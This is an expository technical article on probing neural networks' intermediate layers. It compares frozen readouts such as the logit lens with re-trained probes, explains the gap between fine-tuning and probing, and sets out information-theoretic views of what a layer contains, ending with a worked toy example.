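# Frozen and re-trained probes for reading task information from intermediate layers

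## Hidden states, layers and probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers attach to an intermediate layer of a neural network to find out what information that layer carries. They run inputs through the network without changing it, record the layer's outputs, and train the probe to predict something, such as the object in a photograph or the part of speech of a word, from those outputs alone. If the probe does well on new inputs, researchers usually conclude that the layer carries that information.

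To follow a prediction through a network, a researcher can use the same decoder at every layer or a separate one for each. The two methods often lead to different conclusions about the same network. The difference is hard to understand without some idea of what passes from layer to layer, how the network turns its last layer into an answer, and how researchers fit a classifier.

### From input to hidden states

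A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in numbers and returns new ones. The vector of numbers a layer returns (the activations) is the network's hidden state at that layer. Many papers use the terms "features", "representation" or "embedding" for the same thing.

An image enters the network as pixel values. For text, a language model first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. In the simplest design, it also adds a vector for the token's position (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position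 separately. A transformer has one hidden state per layer and per token position. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 32,000 hidden states, or about 131 million numbers. A probe usually takes one hidden state at a time as input.

In a classical feed-forward network each layer replaces the representation before it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A transformer layer adds to it:

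$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at one token position, and $F_\ell$ is whatever the layer computes. (Strictly, $F_\ell$ also depends on the hidden states at other positions, because of attention.) Written out over all $L$ layers, the last hidden state is the original embedding $h_0$ plus everything the layers have contributed:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

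Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

Because each layer adds to the hidden state, its length is the same at every depth, so a decoder built for the last layer can at least accept the output of the third. Whatever an early layer adds also stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by adding the negative of what is already there, so *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) probably goes too far in treating the additive structure as a guarantee that the stream preserves information. According to Jurafsky and Martin, what the stream represents at a given position also changes with depth, from the current token in the early layers to, usually, the following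 token near the top.

### The output head

A language model ends with a component that turns the last hidden state into a prediction of the next token. This component first normalizes the vector: it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores to probabilities with a function called softmax:

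$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN stands for the normalization. Each score, or logit, is the dot product of the normalized hidden state with one token's row, so a token scores high when the hidden state points in the direction of its row. Softmax exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with six scores, the highest score, 3.2, becomes a probability of 0.74, and the second highest, 1.2, becomes 0.10.

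The normalization and the matrix together make up the model's output head. In an image classifier, the last layer plays the same role and has one row per class. Developers train the output head jointly with all the layers beneath it, but ordinary training applies it only to the last layer's hidden states, so the training loss doesn't measure what it would produce from those of earlier layers.

### Fitting and scoring a linear classifier

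The simplest probe has nearly the same form as the output head. It computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ has one row per class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. To fit it, a researcher needs a training set of hidden states with known labels and a measure of the probe's error on them.

That measure is normally the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a classifier gives a film review a 0.70 probability of being positive. If the review is positive, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36. If it is negative, the correct label has a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is about 1.2. The loss is zero when the correct label has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training loss is the average over all examples.

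Gradient descent then reduces the average loss by repeatedly making small changes to $W$ and $b$ in the direction that lowers it fastest. In the textbook's example of one step, a positive review contains three positive words and two negative ones. With only two class, the classifier needs just one weight for each of the two word counts and one constant. All three start at zero, so each class gets a probability of 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to 0.15 and 0.10 and the constant to 0.05. The probability of the correct class rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.40. The weight on negative words also rises, which is wrong in general, and only further examples will correct it.

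The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, as it could in a network with several layers. This is much of the appeal of linear probes, because a poor score at some layer is then unlikely to be due to an unlucky training run.

A low training loss proves little by itself. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a linear classifier can in general reproduce any labels on as many as 4,097 examples, even random ones. Researchers therefore score a probe on held-out data, which was not used to fit it. They often divide this data into a validation set for choices such as when to stop training and a test set for the final score. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which studies transformers that predict labels for the rows of a table, uses a simple split, training the probes on half of the examples whose labels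 the model has to predict and evaluating them on the other half.

### The thermometers of 2016

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, combined these pieces into a general tool. They note that Montavon and colleagues had scored layers one by one in a similar way in 2011, fitting linear classifiers to a small number of components extracted from each layer, and had found that deeper layers needed fewer components.

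Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once, and said that a probe must never influence the model. While the model is still training, the researcher blocks the probe's gradient from reaching the model's weights. Once the model is finished, the researcher can save its hidden states to disk and train the probes on them, which is much faster. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through one of their networks, but about 6,000 saved examples per second through a probe. The comparison is imperfect because a thermometer uses the same scale everywhere, whereas each layer's probe has its own trainable parameters.

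Their main results concern image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of these, ResNet-50, has 16 residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input much as a transformer layer does. They put a probe after every block to predict the same 1,000 classes. Validation error fell from 0.94 at the first block to 0.31 at the last, rising only once, by 0.01. A probe on the raw input had an error of 0.99.

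Some of that fall could come from the data preparation. The early hidden states of an image network are very large, so the authors pooled each one over the height and width of the image, leaving one number per channel. ResNet-50 has more channels in its later blocks, so probes on those blocks received more inputs.

| Residual blocks | Numbers per image given to the probe | Validation error, first to last block |
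|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The probes after the last three blocks thus had eight times as many inputs as those after the first three, and one of the largest drops in error, from 0.51 to 0.41, coincides with a doubling of inputs. But the number of inputs cannot fully explain the improvement, because the error also falls by 0.26 between blocks 8 and 13, where that number stays constant, and does not fall when the number doubles before block 8. In a second network, Inception v3, the authors instead kept 1,000 random features per layer and again found a nearly steady improvement with depth. They conceded that this method favours layers with only a few thousand features over one with 426,320.

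The classes become steadily more linearly separable with depth. This was surprising because training directly pushes only the last layer to make them so. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but deeper layers make the information easier for a linear classifier to use.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and placed probes on both sides of nearly every operation. Before any training, when all the weights were still random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through the layers. Most of the gain came at the first ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero. The random layers spread the pixels out into a form that suited a linear classifier, and the probe did all of the learning. Stanford's *cs224n 2025 guest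 lecture interpretability* (2025) gives the usual intuition that if the representations encode a concept, "the classifier should have higher accuracy". The MNIST result suggests that this comparison needs a baseline, and an untrained copy of the same network is an obvious candidate.

The researchers also used probes to find faults. They deliberately built a network too deep to train normally, with 128 fully connected layers, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then learned to classify digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers. The training loss alone would not have revealed this.

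Probing has since moved mostly to language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a linear classifier after each layer takes the hidden states as input and predicts a simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. Later studies have not always found the steady improvement across layers reported in 2016. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, cite work by Skean and colleagues (2025) in which the intermediate layers of language models often did better than the final ones on other tasks. In TabPFNv2, a transformer for tables, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports probe accuracy near chance through most of the network and then a jump from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9. *When Does Depth Help?* still found the broad trend, with all three models having higher average probe accuracy across its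 72 tasks in the last third of their layers than in the first.

### One decoder or many

Alain and Bengio fitted a new probe at every layer. ResNet-50's own final classifier could not be applied directly to the first blocks, because it takes 2,048 numbers per image and they output 256. In a transformer, every hidden state has the same length, so a researcher can also apply the output head unchanged at any depth. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction on the assumption that no later layer adds anything to the residual stream. In an example from a Bau Lab course page, applying the output head at successive depths for the sentence "Miles Davis plays the" produces "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

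A decoder fitted to an earlier layer might have found "trumpet" there, so the model may not arrive at the word only at the end. Balef and colleagues tested transformers for tables with the model's original decoder and with decoders trained separately for each layer. The separately trained decoders performed well from early on, while the original decoder did poorly at first and then improved suddenly at later layers. Both methods read the same hidden states, yet their curves differ on how early the model has the answer, and it is unclear which curve to trust.

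## What is fixed and what is trained in each design

The disagreement between Balef and colleagues' two curves must come from the decoders. A readout is any function that turns a hidden state into a prediction, so probes and output heads are both readouts. The quantity a readout experiment measures depends on whether the model's weights change, whether all layers share the same readout parameters, and what the readout learns to predict.

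"Frozen" can refer to the model or to the probe. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, train a separate probe for each layer of a "frozen pretrained model", meaning that the model's weights stay fixed. In a frozen readout, the probe's own parameters stay the same at every layer.

### One set of parameters or many

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a readout and $g(h_\ell;\theta)$ for its prediction from the hidden state at layer $\ell$. A frozen readout has a single set of parameters, $\theta^*$, for all layers:

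$$\hat{y}_\ell = g(h_\ell;\theta^*)$$

A re-trained readout has its own parameters at each layer, which the researcher fits to that layer's hidden states:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = g(h_\ell;\theta_\ell), \qquad \theta_\ell = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(g(h_\ell;\theta),\,y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the target and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples.

Moving a frozen readout from layer 3 to layer 4 changes only its input, so a higher score means that the hidden states at layer 4 suit $\theta^*$ better. With a re-trained readout, the parameters change too, so a higher score means that the best readout the researcher could fit at layer 4 beats the best one at layer 3.

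The readout gap is the difference between the two scores at a given layer. If both readouts have the same form, $\theta^*$ is among the candidates in the minimization, so a fully optimized re-trained readout can't have a higher loss on its training data than the frozen readout. It can still have a higher loss on held-out data, because $\theta_\ell$ may have overfitted.

Both designs keep the model's weights fixed during the measurement, but the model need not have finished training. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, fitted linear probes to the layers of image classifiers at different points in training runs of up to 4,000 passes through the data. The model's own training changed the weights between measurements.

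### Where a frozen readout comes from

The usual choice for $\theta^*$ is the model's own output head. Applying this head to the intermediate layers of a language model is called the logit lens. *When Does Depth Help?* used the same approach on TabPFN-3, a transformer for tables with 24 layers and 512-dimensional hidden states. TabPFN-3's decoder compares the hidden state of the row to be classified with the hidden states of rows whose labels are known. The decoder's parameters are the same at every depth, but the hidden states of the labelled rows change from layer to layer, so the readout can adapt somewhat without training, unlike one that uses a fixed output matrix.

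*When Does Depth Help?* also fitted a separate readout to each layer to check whether the early layers looked weak only because the decoder didn't suit them. Average accuracy still rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer, so the mismatch can't explain all of the improvement with depth.

A researcher can instead fit a probe at one reference layer and apply it unchanged to the others. Balef and colleagues did this with logistic regression, using each layer in turn as the reference. For many properties, the output head is of little use, so a researcher has to train a probe. For example, a language model's head scores possible next tokens, which doesn't directly show whether the current word is a noun.

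The output head is in effect a readout whose reference layer is the last layer, since it was trained on that layer. A low score at another layer may mean only that the layer represents the same information differently from the reference layer, whether the frozen readout is the output head or a separately trained probe.

### Readouts in between

Several methods keep the output head's parameters $\theta^*$ fixed, share them across layers, and train a small correction for each layer. The table shows how quickly the number of trained parameters grows for a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

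| Readout at layer $\ell$ | Formula | Parameters trained per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Output head, unchanged | $g(h_\ell;\theta^*)$ | 0 |
| Learned offset | $g(h_\ell + b_\ell;\theta^*)$ | 4,096 |
| Rescaling and offset | $g(s_\ell \odot h_\ell + b_\ell;\theta^*)$ | 8,192 |
| Full affine map | $g(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell;\theta^*)$ | 16.8 million |
| New output matrix | $\text{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$ | 205 million |

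The offset relaxes the assumption that the remaining layers add nothing. If they add roughly the same vector every time, a constant $b_\ell$ can approximate it.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) also multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its own factor (written $\odot$). This corrects differences of scale between layers, but it can't move information from one entry to another. Nadaf chose this restriction so that the readout would have little capacity to learn the task itself. He calls the method a tuned lens, although the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues uses a full matrix $A_\ell$, which can mix all the entries. Readouts with the same name can therefore differ in parameter count by a factor of about 2,000.

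Both methods start the correction at the identity, so it initially leaves the hidden state unchanged. Before training, the readout therefore gives the same predictions as the unchanged output head, and every later difference comes from training. Belrose and colleagues compare the tuned lens to model stitching, in which researchers use a small trained map to join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. The tuned lens joins two parts of the same network and skips the layers between them.

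The probe of Alain and Bengio, at the far end of the table, trains a new output matrix at every layer. Leaving normalization aside, this matrix can represent anything that an affine map followed by the old head can, since $W_\ell$ could equal $W_U A_\ell$. In practice, Belrose and colleagues found that a new matrix needed considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often ended up with worse predictions. The worse predictions must come from a failure of training, because the new matrix can express the better solution. A poor score from a re-trained readout may therefore reflect its training rather than the layer.

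The per-layer decoders of Balef and colleagues don't fit neatly into the table. They start from the model's original decoder and continue training all of its parameters, separately for each layer, with every other weight in the model fixed. Training can move the parameters away from $\theta^*$, so these are re-trained readouts with a favourable starting point. The decoders were trained on synthetic tables, so they had to learn how to read a layer in general and couldn't fit the labels of the tables later used to test them. A logistic regression probe fitted to one table's labels doesn't separate learning to read the layer from learning the task.

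### The training target

Alain and Bengio trained their probes on the true labels, while Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives at its last layer. These targets favour different answers when the model is wrong. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". Training on true labels pushes the probe towards "Canberra", whereas training on the model's output pushes it towards "Sydney". If a true-label probe produces "Canberra" at some middle layer, the correct answer was recoverable there, even though the model didn't give it. Belrose and colleagues' probe is meant to show how far the model has come towards its final answer.

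Belrose and colleagues preferred to train the readout on the model's own output because this does not reward the readout for learning more than the model has learned. This reasoning seems right, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, a readout trained to match the final output may obscure the intermediate steps of the computation, because its predictions come to resemble the end result.

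Nadaf used another target, the hidden state at the last layer, and minimized the squared distance to it. That loss weights errors in every entry equally, however much the output head uses the entry. Belrose and colleagues' loss counts only errors that change the predicted probabilities. A readout could therefore do well on one loss and badly on the other.

Some readouts have no training target. Applying the output head to an early layer involves no training for that layer. The Jacobian lens also has no training target, even though it has a separate matrix for each layer. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains that researchers compute each matrix from derivatives, by averaging how small changes at that layer affect the last hidden state.

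### Training the model as well

End-to-end fine-tuning also produces a classifier on top of a pre-trained model, and papers often report its score next to those of probes. It measures something different. If $\phi$ stands for the model's own weights, fine-tuning solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(g(h_L(x;\phi);\theta),\,y)\big]$$

where $x$ is the input and $h_L$ the last hidden state. The gradient now passes through the readout into the model and changes the hidden states. New weights can't supply information that the input lacks, but they can preserve details that the old ones discarded. The last hidden state may end up carrying task information that it didn't carry before. A high score shows that the model can learn the task from the labels, and leaves open how much of it the pre-trained hidden states already contained.

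In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report scores for both probing and fine-tuning the same network, SuPreM. The network had been trained to outline organs in 9,200 abdominal CT scans, and the new task was to predict whether a kidney was abnormal. For the probes, the researchers averaged the hidden states over space at five depths and fitted a logistic regression at each. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen abnormal kidney above a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes' AUC rose from 0.482 at the shallowest stage to 0.605 at the fourth, then fell to 0.570 at the deepest. End-to-end fine-tuning reached 0.840.

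Liang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning unlocks a significant part of what SuPreM can transfer to the task. The gap of 0.235 is hard to attribute to fine-tuning alone, because the fine-tuned model also received a mask in which a separate network had marked the kidney tissue, tumours and cysts. Such a mask nearly gives the answer. The description of the probes doesn't mention one. Without a mask, fine-tuned models averaged an AUC of only about 0.71 on scans cropped to the kidneys and 0.63 on whole scans. If the probes had no mask either, fine-tuning itself may add about 0.11 on cropped scans and as little as 0.02 on whole ones. Pooling is a less likely explanation for the gap, since the fine-tuned classifier also used spatially averaged features.

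*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects more cleanly, using models of EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The study fitted a linear probe after every transformer block of two pre-trained models, NeuroRVQ with 12 blocks and REVE with 22, then fitted new probes after fine-tuning. Because both sets of probes have the same form and were trained on their own model's hidden states, a difference between their performance curves points to a change in those states. The curves stayed close together in the early blocks and tended to separate in the middle and late ones, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the hidden states mostly in the later blocks. REVE's curves, however, barely separated on the task of telling open eyes from closed eyes.

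Those curves used the average of the hidden states over all tokens. When Širca and colleagues instead gave the probe all the tokens' hidden states side by side, the pre-trained NeuroRVQ's best block improved from a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.500, which is chance, to 0.822 on a task of detecting the brain's response to a visual target. Across four tasks, NeuroRVQ's probes now peaked in the first four blocks and lost an average of 23% of their peak balanced accuracy by the last block, compared with 2% for REVE's probes.

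They also fine-tuned shortened models, discarding all blocks after a certain depth and putting a classifier on the remaining ones. NeuroRVQ came close to its full performance with 6 blocks and REVE with 14. This gives a third kind of curve over depth, which shows how many blocks a model needs after fine-tuning.

Linear probing and fine-tuning can also disagree about which pre-trained model is best. Across ten datasets, NeuroRVQ came first after fine-tuning, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.707. When the researchers trained only the classifier on top, REVE came first with 0.633. Part of this was due to the classifiers, because REVE's took all the tokens and NeuroRVQ's took their average. Širca and colleagues then gave five models the same linear classifiers on four tasks, where guessing would score 0.44 on average:

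| Model | Classifier only, averaged tokens | Classifier only, all tokens | Fine-tuned, averaged tokens | Fine-tuned, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroRVQ | 0.512 | 0.725 | 0.799 | 0.802 |
| REVE | 0.517 | 0.711 | 0.762 | 0.787 |
| BrainOmni | 0.497 | 0.672 | 0.638 | 0.736 |
| LaBraM | 0.505 | 0.649 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| CBraMod | 0.465 | 0.590 | 0.615 | 0.759 |

Averaging caused much of the pre-trained models' apparent weakness. The larger classifier has far more parameters, but they aren't the main reason for its success, since NeuroRVQ scored only 0.502 when the researchers repeated the averaged vector to fill the larger classifier's input. Fine-tuning made the choice between averaging and the larger classifier matter less for NeuroRVQ, REVE and LaBraM, presumably because the models could adapt their hidden states to the averaging.

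With all tokens, NeuroRVQ ranks first and REVE second in both settings, so the difference between their rankings in the ten-dataset averages was probably due largely to the classifiers. BrainOmni drops from third with a linear probe to last with fine-tuning. A linear probe's score depends on how well the hidden states already separate the classes, while the fine-tuned score depends on how much gradient descent can improve those states with the available labels. CBraMod gained 0.169 from fine-tuning, perhaps because its hidden states contained relevant information in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use but fine-tuning could rearrange. BrainOmni gained only 0.064. About 5 million of its 38 million parameters, in the component that turns the recording into tokens, stayed fixed during fine-tuning, which may have limited its gain.

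A model trained end to end can do well without pre-training. EEGNet, a 3,400-parameter network trained from scratch on each task, averaged 0.647 across the ten datasets. All six pre-trained models scored lower in the original comparison, when only the classifier was trained.

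## What it means for information to be present at a layer

Fine-tuning could apparently use information in CBraMod's hidden states that a linear classifier couldn't. Whether a layer "contains" such information depends on the definition. Under the standard definition from information theory, a deeper layer can never contain more information than an earlier one. Probe scores usually rise with depth, so they must measure something other than information in this sense.

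### Mutual information

The mutual information between a label $Y$ and a hidden state $h$ is the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid h)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that a predictor can reach without seeing $h$. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid h)$ is the lowest average loss it can reach after seeing $h$, however complicated the predictor is. For a label with two equally likely values, $H(Y)$ is one bit, or 0.693 in the natural-log units used for the earlier losses.

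Let $S_\ell$ stand for all the hidden states at layer $\ell$ together. The next layer computes $S_{\ell+1}$ from $S_\ell$ and its own fixed weights, so it has no other source of information about the input. The data-processing inequality follows:

$$I(Y;S_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y;S_\ell)$$

Any prediction that is possible from $S_{\ell+1}$ is also possible from $S_\ell$, because the predictor can first run the layer itself.

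Alain and Bengio started from this inequality. Whether a photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it. A hexadecimal printout of the image file contains it too, but nobody could read the answer from the printout quickly. Alain and Bengio noted that the inequality seems to contradict their probes' falling error. The error can fall because a linear probe can't compute a layer's nonlinear function itself, so it benefits when the network has already done so.

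The inequality allows layers to lose information, but in language models they seem to lose almost none about the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if training starts from random weights, there is zero probability of ending up with a model in which two different prompts collide, meaning they give the same final hidden state at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions. The paper also reports no collisions among about 5 billion pairs of last-token states, at any layer of the models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

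A hidden state that identifies the prompt also determines everything that follows from the prompt. If the prompt contains a forty-digit number, the state contains the information about whether that number is prime, even if the model cannot work it out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about mathematical problems, where the question alone determines the answer. By this standard, the layers of a language model all contain practically the same information.

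### Why a single token position can gain information

The inequality doesn't apply to a single token position, which is all that most probes read. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in a left-to-right model, the hidden state at position $t$ depends on the whole text up to $t$. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the state at layer $\ell+1$ is not a function of the state at the same position in layer $\ell$ alone.

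For example, the word "bank" has the same input embedding in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", so that embedding can't show which meaning applies. One attention layer can copy information from the preceding word, which raises the mutual information between the state at "bank" and the word's meaning above zero. The data processing inequality still holds for the layer as a whole, because the information was already present at another position.

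*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of growth in Llama 3.2-1B. The estimated entropy of the hidden states, taken at selected positions in 262,144 sentences, was higher in deeper layers. At each layer it also levelled off as the preceding text grew longer, which the paper interprets as a limit on how much context a layer can hold before it discards or distorts the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the absence of collisions, unless the entropy estimate misses small differences between states, which seems likely.

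Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states, and their method shows how much work the extraction can take. Moving from left to right, it runs the model on candidate tokens at each position and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the recorded one. On 20-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token in 28 seconds on average. The method needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough in principle, but the researchers left finding an efficient way to do that to future work.

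### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that counts only what a specified set of predictors can extract. In their example, intercepted encrypted messages have as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

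Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The lowest expected loss that members of the family can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big]$$

where $f[h](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label. Writing $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ for the lowest loss without any input, the usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is

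$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid h)$$

Xu and colleagues require the family to include predictors that ignore their input, which a linear classifier can do by setting its weights to zero. Usable information is therefore never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that it can be negative for a single example, when ignoring the input would have given a better prediction.

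If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is a restricted family, usable information no longer obeys the data-processing inequality, so computation can create it, as decryption does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a highly nonlinear encoding can carry a lot of total information but little that the family can use.

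Usable information can also fall with depth. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) fitted linear probes for parts of speech to the 12 layers of RoBERTa, a transformer for text, and found that usable information declined in the later layers. This decline could have reflected a loss of information about the word's identity, which often indicates its part of speech. When they also gave the probe the word's input embedding, so that the hidden state only had to supply what the embedding lacked, the state's contribution persisted into deeper layers. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its embeddings, the advantage over the embedding fell from 0.20 bits at the first layer to 0.16 at the second by the usual method. With the embedding included, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20.

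Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. A linear probe's curve across layers estimates the information that linear classifiers can use, and a different choice of $\mathcal{V}$ could give a differently shaped curve.

### Splitting the loss of a frozen readout

Usable information makes it possible to state exactly where a frozen readout and a re-trained one differ. Let $L_\ell(\theta)$ be the expected loss at layer $\ell$ of a readout with parameters $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain all readouts of the same form. Adding and subtracting two entropies splits the frozen readout's loss into three parts:

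$$L_\ell(\theta^*) = \underbrace{H(Y\mid h_\ell)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid h_\ell) - H(Y\mid h_\ell)}_{\text{shortfall of the family}} + \underbrace{L_\ell(\theta^*) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid h_\ell)}_{\text{parameters fitted elsewhere}}$$

None of the parts can be negative. No readout can avoid the loss from missing information. The shortfall is the extra loss from restricting the readout to a limited class, such as linear functions. The last part arises because the frozen readout's parameters came from another layer.

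With unlimited data, a re-trained readout reaches $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid h_\ell)$, so its loss has only the first two parts. The third part is the readout gap, measured in loss. It can't be negative, so with this much data a re-trained readout never does worse than the frozen one, even on new data, provided that both readouts have the same form and training minimizes the loss that the researcher reports.

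With limited data, training produces parameters $\hat\theta_\ell$ that are usually not the best in the family. The measured gap is then

$$L_\ell(\theta^*) - L_\ell(\hat\theta_\ell) = \big[L_\ell(\theta^*) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid h_\ell)\big] - \big[L_\ell(\hat\theta_\ell) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid h_\ell)\big]$$

The second bracket is the re-trained readout's estimation error. If it exceeds the first bracket, the frozen readout performs better on new data. Xu and colleagues derived a bound on the sampling error of estimated usable information. The bound is larger for richer families and typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data.

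Estimation error can be large enough to produce results that look impossible. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared part-of-speech probes on BERT, a transformer for text, with probes on fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT's hidden state should determine the word, so it can't contain less information than the word's fastText vector. Yet the BERT probes had a higher loss in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, with about 38,000 training tokens, the loss was 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. The researchers attribute this to the finite training sets.

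The amount of training data can also reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) used a similar breakdown to study linear probes on 169 image models. With all of ImageNet's training labels, the probe on a SwAV model reached 76% accuracy and the probe on an MSN model reached 74%. With three labelled images per class, SwAV's probe reached 37% and MSN's reached 63%. SwAV's hidden states were more usable when labels were plentiful, but its probe needed more examples. The ranking of two layers in the same network could reverse in the same way.

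### Three layers with the same information

A toy network shows how the parts of the loss behave. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each layer holds two numbers:

- Layer A holds two random signs, $a$ and $b$, whose product is $y$.
- Layer B holds $(ab, a)$, which is $(y, \text{noise})$.
- Layer C holds $(a, ab)$, which is $(\text{noise}, y)$.

The sign $a$ on its own is unrelated to $y$, so it counts as noise. Layer B is a function of layer A, and layer C swaps B's entries. Both steps are reversible, so every layer contains the full bit about $y$ and has $H(Y\mid h) = 0$.

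A readout computes a score $z$ and gives $y=+1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The classes at B and C are perfectly separable, so unlimited training would make the weights grow forever. To prevent this, suppose scores stay between −4 and 4. A score of size 4 with the correct sign gives the correct label a probability of 0.982, for a loss of 0.018. Giving each label a probability of 0.5 results in a loss of 0.693.

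The best linear readout at layer C multiplies the second entry by 4 and the first by 0. If the same readout is applied to layer B, its input is the noise. The noise agrees with $y$ half the time, which gives a loss of 0.018, and disagrees half the time, which gives a loss of 4.018, so the average loss is 2.018. At layer A the readout's input is $b$, which also agrees with $y$ half the time.

| Readout | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
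|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted at C and frozen | 50%, loss 2.018 | 50%, loss 2.018 | 100%, loss 0.018 |
| Linear, re-trained | 50%, loss 0.693 | 100%, loss 0.018 | 100%, loss 0.018 |
| Two hidden units, re-trained | 100%, loss 0.018 | 100%, loss 0.018 | 100%, loss 0.018 |

The re-trained linear probe finds nothing at layer A, where its best weights are all zero. A probe with two hidden ReLU units solves the task there, since $ab = |a+b| - 1$ and two such units can compute an absolute value. So $y$ first appears at layer A under the nonlinear probe, at B under the re-trained linear probe, and at C under the frozen readout.

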